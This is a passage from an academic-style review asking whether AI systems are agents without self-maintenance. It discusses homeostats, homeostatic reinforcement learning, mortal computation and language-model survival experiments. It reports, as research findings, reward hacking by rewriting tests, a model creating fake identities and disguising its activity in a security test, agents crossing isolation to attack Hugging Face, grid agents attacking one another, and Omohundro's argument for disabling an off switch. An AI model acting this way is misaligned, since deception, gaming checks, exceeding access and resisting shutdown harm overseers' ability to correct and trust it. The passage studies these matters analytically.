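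Requiring anticipation would not by itself exclude thermostats. Many older models contain a small heating element, called an anticipator, that warms the sensor so that the furnace shuts off before the room overshoots the target temperature. López-Díaz and Gershenson would exclude thermostats because people supply the target and repair the parts. They consider this a fact about present machines, not a limit on what machines could be, and would accept a non-living system that met the same conditions.

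Their theory separates an agent from a merely self-maintaining cell more clearly than Di Paolo's adaptivity does. It is less helpful in explaining the patient who chooses to die, because even open-endedness, as they define it, is a capacity to revise what viability requires. The patient isn't trying to remain viable at all.

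## The argument that AI systems are not agents because they do not maintain themselves

A language-model agent can spend hours repairing a program, and usually nothing it does in that time helps to keep it running. Several philosophers and biologists conclude that it isn't really an agent. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent in the full sense acts by intrinsic norms, standards of success and failure that come from the agent itself and not from a designer or user.
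2. Such norms arise only in a system that keeps itself in existence.
3. Language models, and the agents built on them, do not keep themselves in existence.

If all three are true, no current AI system is an agent in the full sense. Nobody denies that these programs edit files and send messages, but people disagree about whether the program itself does these things or people use the program to do them, as a driver uses a car to turn a corner.

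### Five versions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the fullest version. They apply to ChatGPT the three conditions that Barandiaran had helped to formulate in 2009:

- **Individuality** fails because people maintain the system. It is also hard to say what the system is, since the network only transforms whatever numbers it receives and the hardware is indifferent to which program it runs.
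- **Normativity** fails because nothing the system does puts its existence at risk. Its standard of error during training, the loss function, comes from engineers.
- **Interactional asymmetry** is partly met. A model only responds to prompts, but in an agent its own outputs become later inputs, so it does something to set its own course.

This version uses all three premises, with a broad reading of the second. Barandiaran and Almendros think a network of habits can sustain itself much as a metabolism does. On their view, a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper is maintaining an identity as a philosopher, and the norm comes from that identity. They therefore don't claim that an agent's norms must concern food or bodily survival.

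Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, relies most on the second premise. He argues that the first goal of any organism is to keep manufacturing itself, and that nobody gave it that goal. People give an algorithm its instructions, objectives and data, so it "always acts on behalf of an agent". He also strengthens the third premise by claiming that programs on digital computers could never produce themselves as cells do.

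The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein accept the second and third premises and add that materials matter. A hammer can be made of wood or steel, but they hold that a living thing's functions are inseparable from its proteins, membranes and DNA. They conclude that any agency a machine seems to have belongs to the people who made it. The claim about materials is the weakest part of their case. Every uncontroversial agent so far is made of cells, but all known cells descend from a common ancestor, so they are only one example of what an agent can be made of.

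Denis Noble and his brother Raymond rely mainly on the first premise, but they interpret it differently. They say an agent chooses creatively. It generates variations by chance and picks one that fits the problem, as the immune system does with antibodies. They argue that adding random numbers to an algorithm wouldn't be enough, because people would have put the randomness there. This version of the argument barely depends on the second premise. The Nobles accept that engineers might one day reproduce the whole process, and they ask whether the result would be alive.

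In 2024, Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues compared generative AI with the predictive models that, according to Friston, brains use. They contrasted organisms, which act to stay alive and test their predictions against the results, with language models, which learn passively from text. Their conclusion is more about understanding than agency, but it relies on the claim that meaning depends on life-sustaining action, which is similar to the second premise. The conclusion applies less clearly to models that have also learned by trying out commands and seeing what happens.

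### Whether an agent needs norms of its own

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models count as agents fairly easily under other philosophies of mind. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. If someone reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep rain off and takes one, functionalists care about the inference, and a language model can make the same inference and tell its owner to take an umbrella. The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires only that an agent be able to act without direct outside control, and describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence".

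Barandiaran and Almendros find this too broad. They say that reaching for a bicycle is an action, while being blown towards it by the wind is only an event, and that a system's outputs aren't actions just because they are outputs. This is a good objection to counting everything a computer does as an action, but it has less force against definitions that require the outputs to depend on a goal.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes a definition of that sort, based on how a system learned. In supervised learning, a program learns to match each input with the right output. In reinforcement learning, the program tries different outputs and receives a numerical reward, and its outputs affect which inputs it gets next. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can produce agents, at least in a minimal sense, because unlike supervised learning, it is sensitive to what an output is good for later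 on.

Suppose a program answers customers' questions and earns one point for each right answer. It is right 60% of the time from memory and 90% of the time if it first opens a manual. Opening the manual earns no points by itself, but a program that learns from the reward for the whole conversation will learn to do it because it raises the expected score. A program trained only to imitate transcripts will open the manual about as often as the people in them did, whether or not that helps. By this standard, a model trained only to predict text is not an agent, but developers now also put most chatbots and coding agents through reinforcement learning.

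Language-model agents also do well on the tests of agency that ignore survival. If a capable coding agent's tools are altered so that the usual command for saving a file deletes it, the agent will often notice the missing file and find another way to save its work. It has adapted to a change in the consequences of its actions, which a single *E. coli* cell can't do. The coding agent is therefore more of an agent than the bacterium on accounts based on the flexible pursuit of goals, but less of one on the enactive account.

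Defenders of the first premise reply that flexible behaviour shows how well a system pursues a goal, but not whether the goal is its own. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) call the work of coding agents "sophisticated automation, not autonomy", because people define the tasks and judge the results. Other people also define most employees' tasks and judge their results, but employees have their own reasons for taking the job, such as needing to pay rent. We have no similar explanation for why a coding agent would want its task done.

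This seems right, but whether we need the premise depends on why we are asking. If we want to know whether anything matters to the system, a goal that somebody has merely installed isn't enough. If we want to predict what the system will do or stop it from doing harm, we have to know which goals it pursues and how well, and it makes little difference whose they are.

### Whether training can supply norms

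On Millikan's account, selection gives the receptors of *E. coli* a function, because ancestors with such receptors found food. Training resembles selection in some ways. In one common method, a model makes several attempts at the same problem and a program scores them. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. In the simplest version, the training program adjusts the weights in proportion to these differences, making the steps in the right attempts more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less so. If the right attempts tended to include a check of the arithmetic, the model will check its arithmetic more often, and it will have this disposition because checking worked.

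This is also close to what the Nobles mean by harnessing chance, because the model varies its attempts at random and training keeps the ones that work. They could object that people, not the model, designed the training procedure, but organisms didn't design their own immune systems either.

Training usually alters a single set of weights, whereas natural selection acts on a population of copies. Millikan's basic definition of function requires copying, but the philosopher Justin Garson has extended it to parts that a system retains without copying them, such as connections between nerve cells that last because of what they do. If his extension is sound, the lack of copying in training does not prevent the parts of an AI system from having functions.

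A more natural objection is that people choose the score, but shepherds also chose which dogs to breed, and a sheepdog still does its own herding. People also have imperfect control over what they reward. A model rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests may learn to rewrite the tests. On an account like Garson's, the function of its disposition is then to get the tests to pass by whatever means, although nobody wanted that, so the model's norm can differ from its designer's wishes.

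Some organisms sacrifice themselves, which is a problem if their primary goal is to stay alive. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most such cases by the benefit to offspring and relatives. If so, selection can give an organism a goal that conflicts with its own survival, which raises the question of whether another selective process could give goals to something that isn't alive. Jaeger could answer that a bee that sacrifices itself already manufactures itself and has goals, and that selection only changes which goals it has.

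Defenders of the second premise can give a better reply, that having a function doesn't make something an agent. Corkscrews have functions, partly because earlier corkscrews pulled corks, but nobody thinks a corkscrew is an agent. Training might likewise explain what a model's dispositions are for without making failure bad for the model. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so a wrong answer does it no harm. A low score during training changes the weights, but that harms the model only if it already had an interest in staying as it was. Training can therefore explain why there is a standard that a model's behaviour meets or misses, but not how the model could have anything at stake, so the second premise survives on that point.

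*The Problem of Meaning*, an essay on Friston's free energy principle, suggests a different source of norms. It proposes that an artificial agent could have an intrinsic norm if it always acted to minimise expected free energy. Roughly, the agent would choose actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about its surroundings and lead to observations it prefers. The essay considers the objection that such a program might model autonomy without being autonomous, and that autonomy might need a material body.

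A simpler difficulty is that somebody has to specify which observations the program prefers. Friston ties an organism's preferences to the states in which it persists, but a programmer could give the program any preference, including one for being switched off. Minimising expected free energy is a way of pursuing preferences, so we would still need to know where they came from.

### Whether AI systems maintain themselves

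If dependence on others ruled out self-maintenance, very few things would count as maintaining themselves, because no organism stays in existence without help. Aphids depend on bacteria inside their cells for amino acids missing from their diet of sap, and those bacteria can't live anywhere else. A newborn baby soon dies if nobody feeds it. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves mention a hospital patient who is being looked after by a nurse, and they say that he is not the agent of his own care. He is still an individual with norms, though.

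Defenders can answer that the patient's body still does most of its own maintenance. The nurse brings food and medicine, but the patient's cells make their own proteins and repair their own DNA. People and other machines do all the physical upkeep for a running language model. This difference seems large enough to save the third premise for now.

#### Which system we mean

Whether an AI system maintains itself might depend on what we count as the system. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, report that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes several things that a chatbot's user might be talking to. They include the model, the hardware that runs it, and a "thread" tied to the memory of one conversation. None of these maintains itself, which is clear for the model's weights and the hardware. A thread's earlier text shapes what comes next, but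 it doesn't keep the computer running or prevent anyone from ending the conversation.

The thread, or an agent with a long-term memory, has a slightly better chance under Barandiaran and Almendros's broader reading of the second premise. Suppose an agent keeps a file of instructions to itself, follows them, and rewrites the file after each session. Its way of working then persists partly because it keeps acting that way, as a habit does. Masumori and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in their own agents as "a limited but operational self-reconstructive loop". But a human habit fades without practice, whereas the agent's instructions will still be there a year after it stops, so the loop lacks the precariousness that is supposed to give rise to norms.

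A company together with its data centre is a much more plausible self-maintaining system than the model, since it must earn enough to pay for its own upkeep or go bankrupt. The philosopher Christian List argues that suitably organised companies are agents. But if he is right, the agent is the company, which uses the model as it uses its payroll system.

That would be less reassuring if AI systems made most of the company's decisions. Their role in the company would then be roughly like that of a brain in an animal. A brain doesn't feed itself either, but we usually still consider its contribution to the animal's agency important.

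#### Maintenance in degrees

Self-maintenance might also come in degrees. Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure is all or nothing for a given set of constraints, but the set can include more or less of what a system needs. Data centres already have software that repairs other software. When a server fails, a scheduling program restarts its jobs on another machine, and storage systems rebuild lost data from spare copies. A coding agent that fixes a fault in the program that runs it does a little more of its own maintenance. Over five years, a model in constant use needs its crashed programs restarted, its worn-out chips replaced and its electricity paid for, and machines now do much of the restarting but very little of the rest.

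If agency varies with self-maintenance, some AI systems would be agents to a slight degree. Defenders of the argument can reply that restarting a program doesn't produce any of the parts that wear out. That is correct for physical self-production, but Barandiaran and Almendros can't dismiss degrees of agency altogether, since they accept that language-model agents partly meet one of their three conditions.

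#### Whether the obstacle is permanent

Jaeger thinks the third premise will stay true because engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware. A cell makes the enzymes that read its genome, but a program doesn't build the processor it runs on. He says putting the program in a robot wouldn't change this.

Jaeger is right about present computers, but he overstates the contrast with cells, which he says have no such separation. The genome transplants by Lartigue and colleagues show that a bacterium can run on a related species' DNA, so cells do have a partial separation. Von Neumann's design also counts against Jaeger's argument, because it keeps the description apart from the machinery and still reproduces both. An automated industry that made chips from raw materials, and ran on those chips, would do something similar. Nobody is close to building one because chips are hard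 to make, but Jaeger's argument does not show that it is impossible.

### What the argument predicts

Even if all three premises are true, they imply nothing about which tasks an AI system can perform unless some ability depends on having intrinsic norms. Several defenders of the argument claim that some abilities do, and these claims are easier to test than the three premises.

Barandiaran and Almendros say that models can find their errors when someone asks, but "never 'realize' their mistake unless prompted to do so". They take this as a sign that models lack norms. It was a fair description of most chatbots in 2023, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had begun to stop midway through a solution and re-examine earlier steps. The training rewarded correct answers and a required format but included no examples of such corrections. If the training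 itself counts as prompting, then no trained model could be a counterexample to the claim, and the same reasoning would apply to animals, which also learn from experience to correct their mistakes.

They are more cautious about how well language-model agents will perform, which they call an open empirical question. They worry that small errors add up. If each step of a task goes right 98% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. They also note that some tasks are easy for people and hard for models, and cite the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of small games without instructions in which a player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning.

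Models have since improved greatly on this benchmark. People can solve all the games, while the best model scored 0.5% when the full version came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the Foundation's standard set-up. It scored 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

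These scores bear more directly on Jaeger, who lists seven features of general intelligence and thinks algorithms can deal only with reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, and forming new representations of what one knows. A player of an unexplained game has to form some idea of what the game is about before there is a definite problem to solve. Jaeger could reply that each game has a fixed grid, a few possible moves and a definite way to win, which makes it a "small world", his term for a setting where everything is already well defined. But the player's situation is still ill-defined at the start. The results leave open his claim about the wider world, but they make it hard to believe that algorithms can't handle ill-defined problems at all.

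His claim about goals is harder to assess. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) recounts a UK AI Security Institute report on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The model researched the people who maintained some software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls aims like these instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach the goal it was given.

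Fourie also cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

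Jaeger can trace all of this back to tasks that people set, and no one has clearly shown a language model adopting a final goal unconnected to its instructions or training. It isn't obvious what adopting such a goal would look like in a person either, since so much of what people want comes from evolution and upbringing. But it is a stretch to say that the agents attacked Hugging Face "on behalf of" OpenAI, which hadn't asked them to and acted to contain them.

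The incidents count most against Jaeger's practical advice, which is that discussion of AI should concentrate on the dangers of narrow tools because true artificial agency is so unlikely. Systems that meet none of his conditions for agency have now deceived people and broken into other organisations' computers. He could call this mimicry, as he could anything an algorithm does, but a fake identity would still deceive people just as well.

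### A typology of agency

Fourie's paper, from August 2026, asks which type of agency an AI system might have. It classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its bearer (human or non-human), which gives eight combinations:

| Nature | Mode | Bearer | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
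| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation that bears guilt for a war | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A corporation with moral duties | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system that is morally responsible | Controversial |

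Current AI systems are candidates only for the two controversial types of agency, moral and legal, and Fourie doesn't claim that they have either. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. It requires more than legal personhood, since a child has rights but generally can't make a contract. Fourie suggests considering legal agency for AI systems whose persistent and hard-to-detect behaviour can't adequately be attributed to a particular human decision. This would be in addition to the responsibility of developers and owners, which would remain.

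The typology helps here mainly by separating legal agency from the three-premise argument. The law gives corporations legal agency whether or not they have intrinsic norms. Someone could accept all three premises and still favour legal agency for some AI systems, or reject them and still oppose it.

The argument becomes relevant again when a court has to impose a penalty. A fine deters a company because the people who own and run it would rather keep the money. If nothing is at stake for an AI system, a penalty would probably affect it only indirectly, through its owners. Fourie recognises that working out how to hold such a system accountable would be harder than granting it the status. He also considers AI systems only as individuals, which doesn't suit the Hugging Face attack well. About 700 agents acting together look more like a collective, and his only conventional non-human type is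 collective.

### Whether consciousness needs an organism

A related claim is that only a living organism can be conscious. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, imagine having enough power for either an AI system that begs to be kept running or a premature baby's incubator, but not both. They would unplug the AI. Most people would surely agree, but their agreement is poor evidence for the theory, because someone who thought the AI might well be conscious could still save the baby.

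Bekkers and Ciaunica hold that experience is fundamental to reality and that a self-producing body is what a conscious subject looks like from outside. They define consciousness as the underlying process of living through events and staying alive, which they distinguish from how things feel. An AI system does not keep itself alive, so by this definition it is not conscious. But the worry about the begging machine was that it might suffer, and suffering is a matter of how things feel. Bekkers and Ciaunica answer that any feeling without life would be so unlike ours that it would need a different word. Perhaps it would, but the feeling could be just as painful whatever it was called.

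Chandaria and colleagues treat the organism as one of five levels on which consciousness might depend. The others are behaviour, computation, a system's internal causal structure, and the organism together with its environment. Their illustrative estimates of the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one weights the levels and reads the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not a measurement.

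Consciousness is a separate question because it can exist without agency, and agency without it. Enactivists count a bacterium as an agent, but few people think it feels anything. Patients occasionally wake during surgery while paralysed by a drug, and they can feel pain without being able to move. Showing that an AI system is not an agent would therefore not rule out that it can suffer, and its risk of breaking into somebody's computer would be no lower if we learned that it can't.

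## AI systems made to depend on their own upkeep

The third of the argument's three premises would no longer hold if engineers built AI systems that had to keep themselves running. Researchers have built machines that regulate themselves since the 1940s, and some now give language models a budget and count them as dead when it runs out. It is fairly clear what these systems do, but much less clear whether any of them has something to lose.

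### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how a brain could be a machine and still adapt. He began with "essential variables", quantities that are closely tied to an animal's survival and linked so that a large change in one sooner or later disturbs the others. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury, but little happens if his hair goes from four inches to one. By Ashby's definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside its limits.

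In 1948 W. Ross Ashby completed a machine called the homeostat. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's angle determines the current its unit sends to the other three, and that current moves their magnets. Depending on how the connections are set, the magnets either settle in the centre and return there after a push, or swing further and further out.

When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch moves to another of its 25 positions and changes that unit's settings. The switch keeps moving until the magnet comes back. Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers. The four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. In one trial with a single unit, he reversed a connection and the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

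Ashby compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's autopilot. If a mechanic connects the autopilot to the wing controls the wrong way round, it will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but only until the error became large enough to trigger new settings.

The magnets' angles serve as essential variables, but the homeostat would run just as long if they stayed outside their limits. *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive* contrasts such machines with living things, which actively pursue goals. Another commentary on the same article, *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, points out that Ashby built the homeostat to study adaptation, which is distinct from autonomy. Both seem right. The homeostat shows that a machine can adapt to changes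 its designer did not foresee, even if it would keep running regardless of the result.

### Reward as a return to the set point

The homeostat tries settings blindly, whereas an animal learns which actions bring food. Reinforcement learning explains that kind of learning but usually takes the reward for granted. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that the reward is a fall in the animal's overall need, which they call its drive:

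D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here hᵢ is the current level of a regulated quantity, such as blood glucose or body temperature, and hᵢ* is its set point. H stands for all the current levels together, and K stands for the changes an outcome, such as a meal, makes to them. The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with each shortage.

Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, so that a single shortage of d units produces a drive of d². Two units of food are then worth 10² − 8² = 36 to an animal that is 10 units short, but only 4² − 2² = 12 to one that is 4 units short. If the second animal is also 4 units short of water, the same food is worth only about 6. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier animal and less rewarding to one that is also thirsty.

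It also gives animals a reason to value early rewards more than late ones. Suppose an animal's drive is 4 and it can bring it down to 0 at once, or let it rise to 10 first. The rewards add up to 4 either way, since −6 + 10 = 4, so a learner that simply added them up would have no reason to avoid nearly starving. If each step of delay cuts a reward by 10%, the direct route is still worth 4, but the detour is worth only −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3. In general, if γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay, the total is

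D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are its later values. As long as γ is below 1, maximising reward is the same as minimising discounted need, as Keramati and Gutkin prove.

Their theory also covers needs that have not yet arisen. In an experiment they describe, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated learner rewarded according to the formula acquired the same response.

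A programmer could build this formula into any robot. But the set point would be a number in a program, and a robot that strayed from it would only get a low score, whereas an animal whose glucose falls too far suffers damage to the brain it learns with.

### A network that can impair its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to give a program something closer to that vulnerability. They complained that earlier "homeostatic" networks kept arbitrary numbers within a range without exposing their own operation to the consequences of what they did. Their network classifies pictures of handwritten digits, and the digits affect its learning rate, which determines how much its weights change after each picture. The digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, for example after every 100 pictures, the network can accept or reject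 the effect of the digit in front of it:

1. It classifies the digit and so predicts whether the learning rate would rise or fall.
2. It simulates itself on the most recent pictures, once at the changed rate and once at the present one.
3. It accepts the change only if the changed rate gives better accuracy.

Man and colleagues made the environment unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that zeros, for example, became "nines". Without any swaps, a similar network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one, and the gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps per pass through the training pictures. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 pictures, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. These results are averages of 20 runs.

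Man and colleagues conclude that vulnerability helps a learner when its world changes quickly. A simpler explanation is that a higher learning rate helps. The self-regulating network raised its learning rate while the other network's stayed at 0.005, and a higher constant rate might have worked just as well. The researchers also did not compare their network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates.

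The network is also less vulnerable than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, a misread digit changes the learning rate in the way the network predicted, not in the way the true digit would have, so the network only undergoes effects it has already tested on itself. It would keep running even if its learning rate became useless.

### Mortal computation

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used the term "mortal computation" for computing in which what a machine has learned cannot be separated from its hardware. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because if one computer breaks, another can load the same weights. That works only if different chips carry out the same instructions identically, which takes a lot of power. Hinton suggested that a machine could use much less power if it learned to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, but its weights would then not work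 on any other machine.

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, add that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on those data. A chip that computes inside its own memory avoids this energy use. They also want a mortal computer to have a boundary, sensors and actuators, and some means of producing and repairing its own parts. These requirements go far beyond hardware whose skills nobody can copy, and a machine that met them would be close to an artificial organism.

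A thing does not have a stake in surviving just because it cannot be copied. A trained chip of the kind Hinton describes could sit on a shelf and do nothing to prevent its own decay, like an oil painting.

Kiefer argues that real motivation requires mortal computation. He thinks the lack of it in digital agents helps explain reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. One of his examples is a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess. This is weak evidence, because animals do something similar. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals overeat very tasty food because its taste misleads the brain about how far the food will reduce their need. If reward hacking showed that digital agents lack real motivation, this overeating would show that animals lack it too.

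### Language models under scarcity

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares with food scattered over it. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 from a piece of food. An agent that ran out of energy died. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that they could share energy, reproduce, or "attack and kill" other agents to take their energy, but did not tell them to survive.

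In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. One version of the prompt added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
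| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In another test, an agent had instructions in its prompt to fetch treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the agent had to cross poison that would make it "die soon", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied.

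Masumori and Ikegami call the scarcity results evidence of "genuine survival instincts", which is much too strong. They do not give the number of trials, but their averages and spreads are consistent with six per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time. Five of the eight models never attacked. They include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which casts doubt on the further claim that larger models are more aggressive.

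The treasure test has a different problem, which is that an agent that stayed back may simply have recognised that the task was impossible. Models that always complied got only about half as far through the poison as they did along the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure.

### OpenLife

Events on the grid had no consequences outside the simulation. In OpenLife, reported in June 2026, Masumori and colleagues gave six agents internet access and a budget for their own computing. Two ran on Claude models, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on Gemma, a smaller model on a local computer. Each use of a model reduced the budget, and the researchers counted running out of money as death. Nobody assigned the agents any tasks.

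After about 85 days, the agents had earned $5. The money came from a stranger who bought a short book that one agent, called sami, had compiled from its essays. None of the agents earned enough to keep running once the starting balance of $600 was spent, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day.

The agents did more than these earnings suggest. One, called uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music. After another, called liv, accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it, the agents devised a system for vouching for one another's identity. But Masumori and colleagues found them much worse at identifying what would help them persist than at solving problems somebody had set. It was also hard for them to earn money on the internet, since many sites require users to give a phone number or pass a test designed to keep programs out.

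People helped throughout by creating accounts, repairing failures and making changes that the agents asked for. Early on, a timer woke sami every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

The researchers also changed what the agents read about themselves. The underlying software described each agent as a personal assistant and forbade it to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed this and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity rose steeply afterwards. Masumori and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the new description from anything that arose by itself. They say OpenLife is not a controlled experiment and do not claim to have created artificial life or full autonomy.

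### A stake or only a rule

These systems differ in what happens when they fail to regulate themselves:

| System | What it regulates | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Angles of its magnets | Its connections change and it runs on |
| Simulated animal of Keramati and Gutkin | Distance from a set point | It gets a lower reward |
| Network of Man and colleagues | Its learning rate | It learns badly |
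| Agent on the grid | An energy count | The program removes it |
| OpenLife agent | A sum of money | It stops, unless somebody pays |

A budget can be a real constraint even if other people set it. A laboratory rat that has to press a lever for food can starve under a rule that somebody invented. But the rat already needs food, and the rule only determines how it gets it. Running out of money doesn't harm an OpenLife agent in the same way. The agent works as well on its last dollar as on its first, and when the money runs out, its files are intact and somebody could restart it a year later. In practice, the researchers paid for it to continue.

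If they had permanently erased an agent's memory when its money ran out, its actions would have made a lasting difference to whether it continued, so information about its earnings would have counted as semantic information. But the agent would still not have been precarious in the enactivists' sense, because it would have persisted if somebody had cancelled the rule, whereas nobody can cancel the decay of a cell's enzymes.

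A budget for computing makes an agent's continuation depend on its behaviour, but gives little reason to think that stopping would be bad for it. The balance is a number stored outside the model, which anyone with access can raise without changing the model, and paying for computing doesn't rebuild any part of the agent. A defender could answer that computing really does cost money, and that researchers set an agent's conditions just as physics sets a cell's. The two cases still differ, because physical processes wear out the cell's own parts.

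### Three sources of self-preserving behaviour

A system can act to keep itself going for at least three reasons, and what it does may look the same in each case.

- **Constitutive:** the behaviour is part of what makes the system exist, as when a cell repairs its membrane. Without such activity there would soon be no cell.
- **Instrumental:** staying in operation helps the system to reach some other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves for this reason.
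- **Imitated:** the system learned from text in which people and fictional robots fight for their lives, and it produces what such a character would do. Masumori and Ikegami explain their own results roughly like this, though they also call the behaviour an instinct.

To put Omohundro's argument in numbers, suppose an agent is certain to finish a task unless somebody switches it off first, which has a 10% chance of happening. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%. If it cares only about the task, disabling the switch is worth up to a tenth of the task's value to it. The argument fails if a replacement would finish the task equally well, or if the agent's goal includes stopping when somebody tells it to.

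Experiments could separate the three reasons by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Constitutive | Instrumental | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the behaviour | The system breaks down by itself | It runs on, but may miss its goal | It runs on |
| Let a replacement finish the task | No effect | The behaviour should stop | Little effect |
| Describe the same situation as a different kind of story | No effect | No effect if the expected consequences are the same | The behaviour should change |
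| Train without stories about survival | No effect | It should reappear in a good enough planner | It should largely disappear |

The existing results mostly suggest imitation. Nobody gave the two starving agents a task, so their survival could not have served one. GPT-4o attacked less often when a sentence in the prompt described the situation as a game, although the word "game" may also have changed how the model interpreted dying. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with both prompts, which fits either imitation or a goal that the model inferred. The OpenLife agents became more active after the researchers told them they were alive, as expected if a model is playing the character in its prompt. None of these agents would have broken down on its own if somebody had prevented these behaviours.

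The agents' stated reasons tell us little about why they act. Before one attack on the grid, an agent sent the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." A model could write that whether it was planning or role-playing.

### Why instrumental self-preservation matters for safety

Researchers have also reported that some models act to avoid being replaced. If such behaviour is instrumental, it requires a goal and enough planning skill to predict that being switched off would hinder that goal, but not life, feelings or any stake in the outcome. It could therefore become more common as models get better at long tasks. Training may also encourage it, since an agent interrupted halfway through a task may earn no reward.

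Imitated self-preservation can do just as much harm when it happens, for example if an agent breaks into a computer because it is playing a frightened robot. Developers might reduce this imitation by changing the training text or the prompt, but a capable planner could work out again that its goal requires it to keep running. To deal with that, developers would have to make sure the agent loses nothing by stopping and cannot tamper with its off switch.

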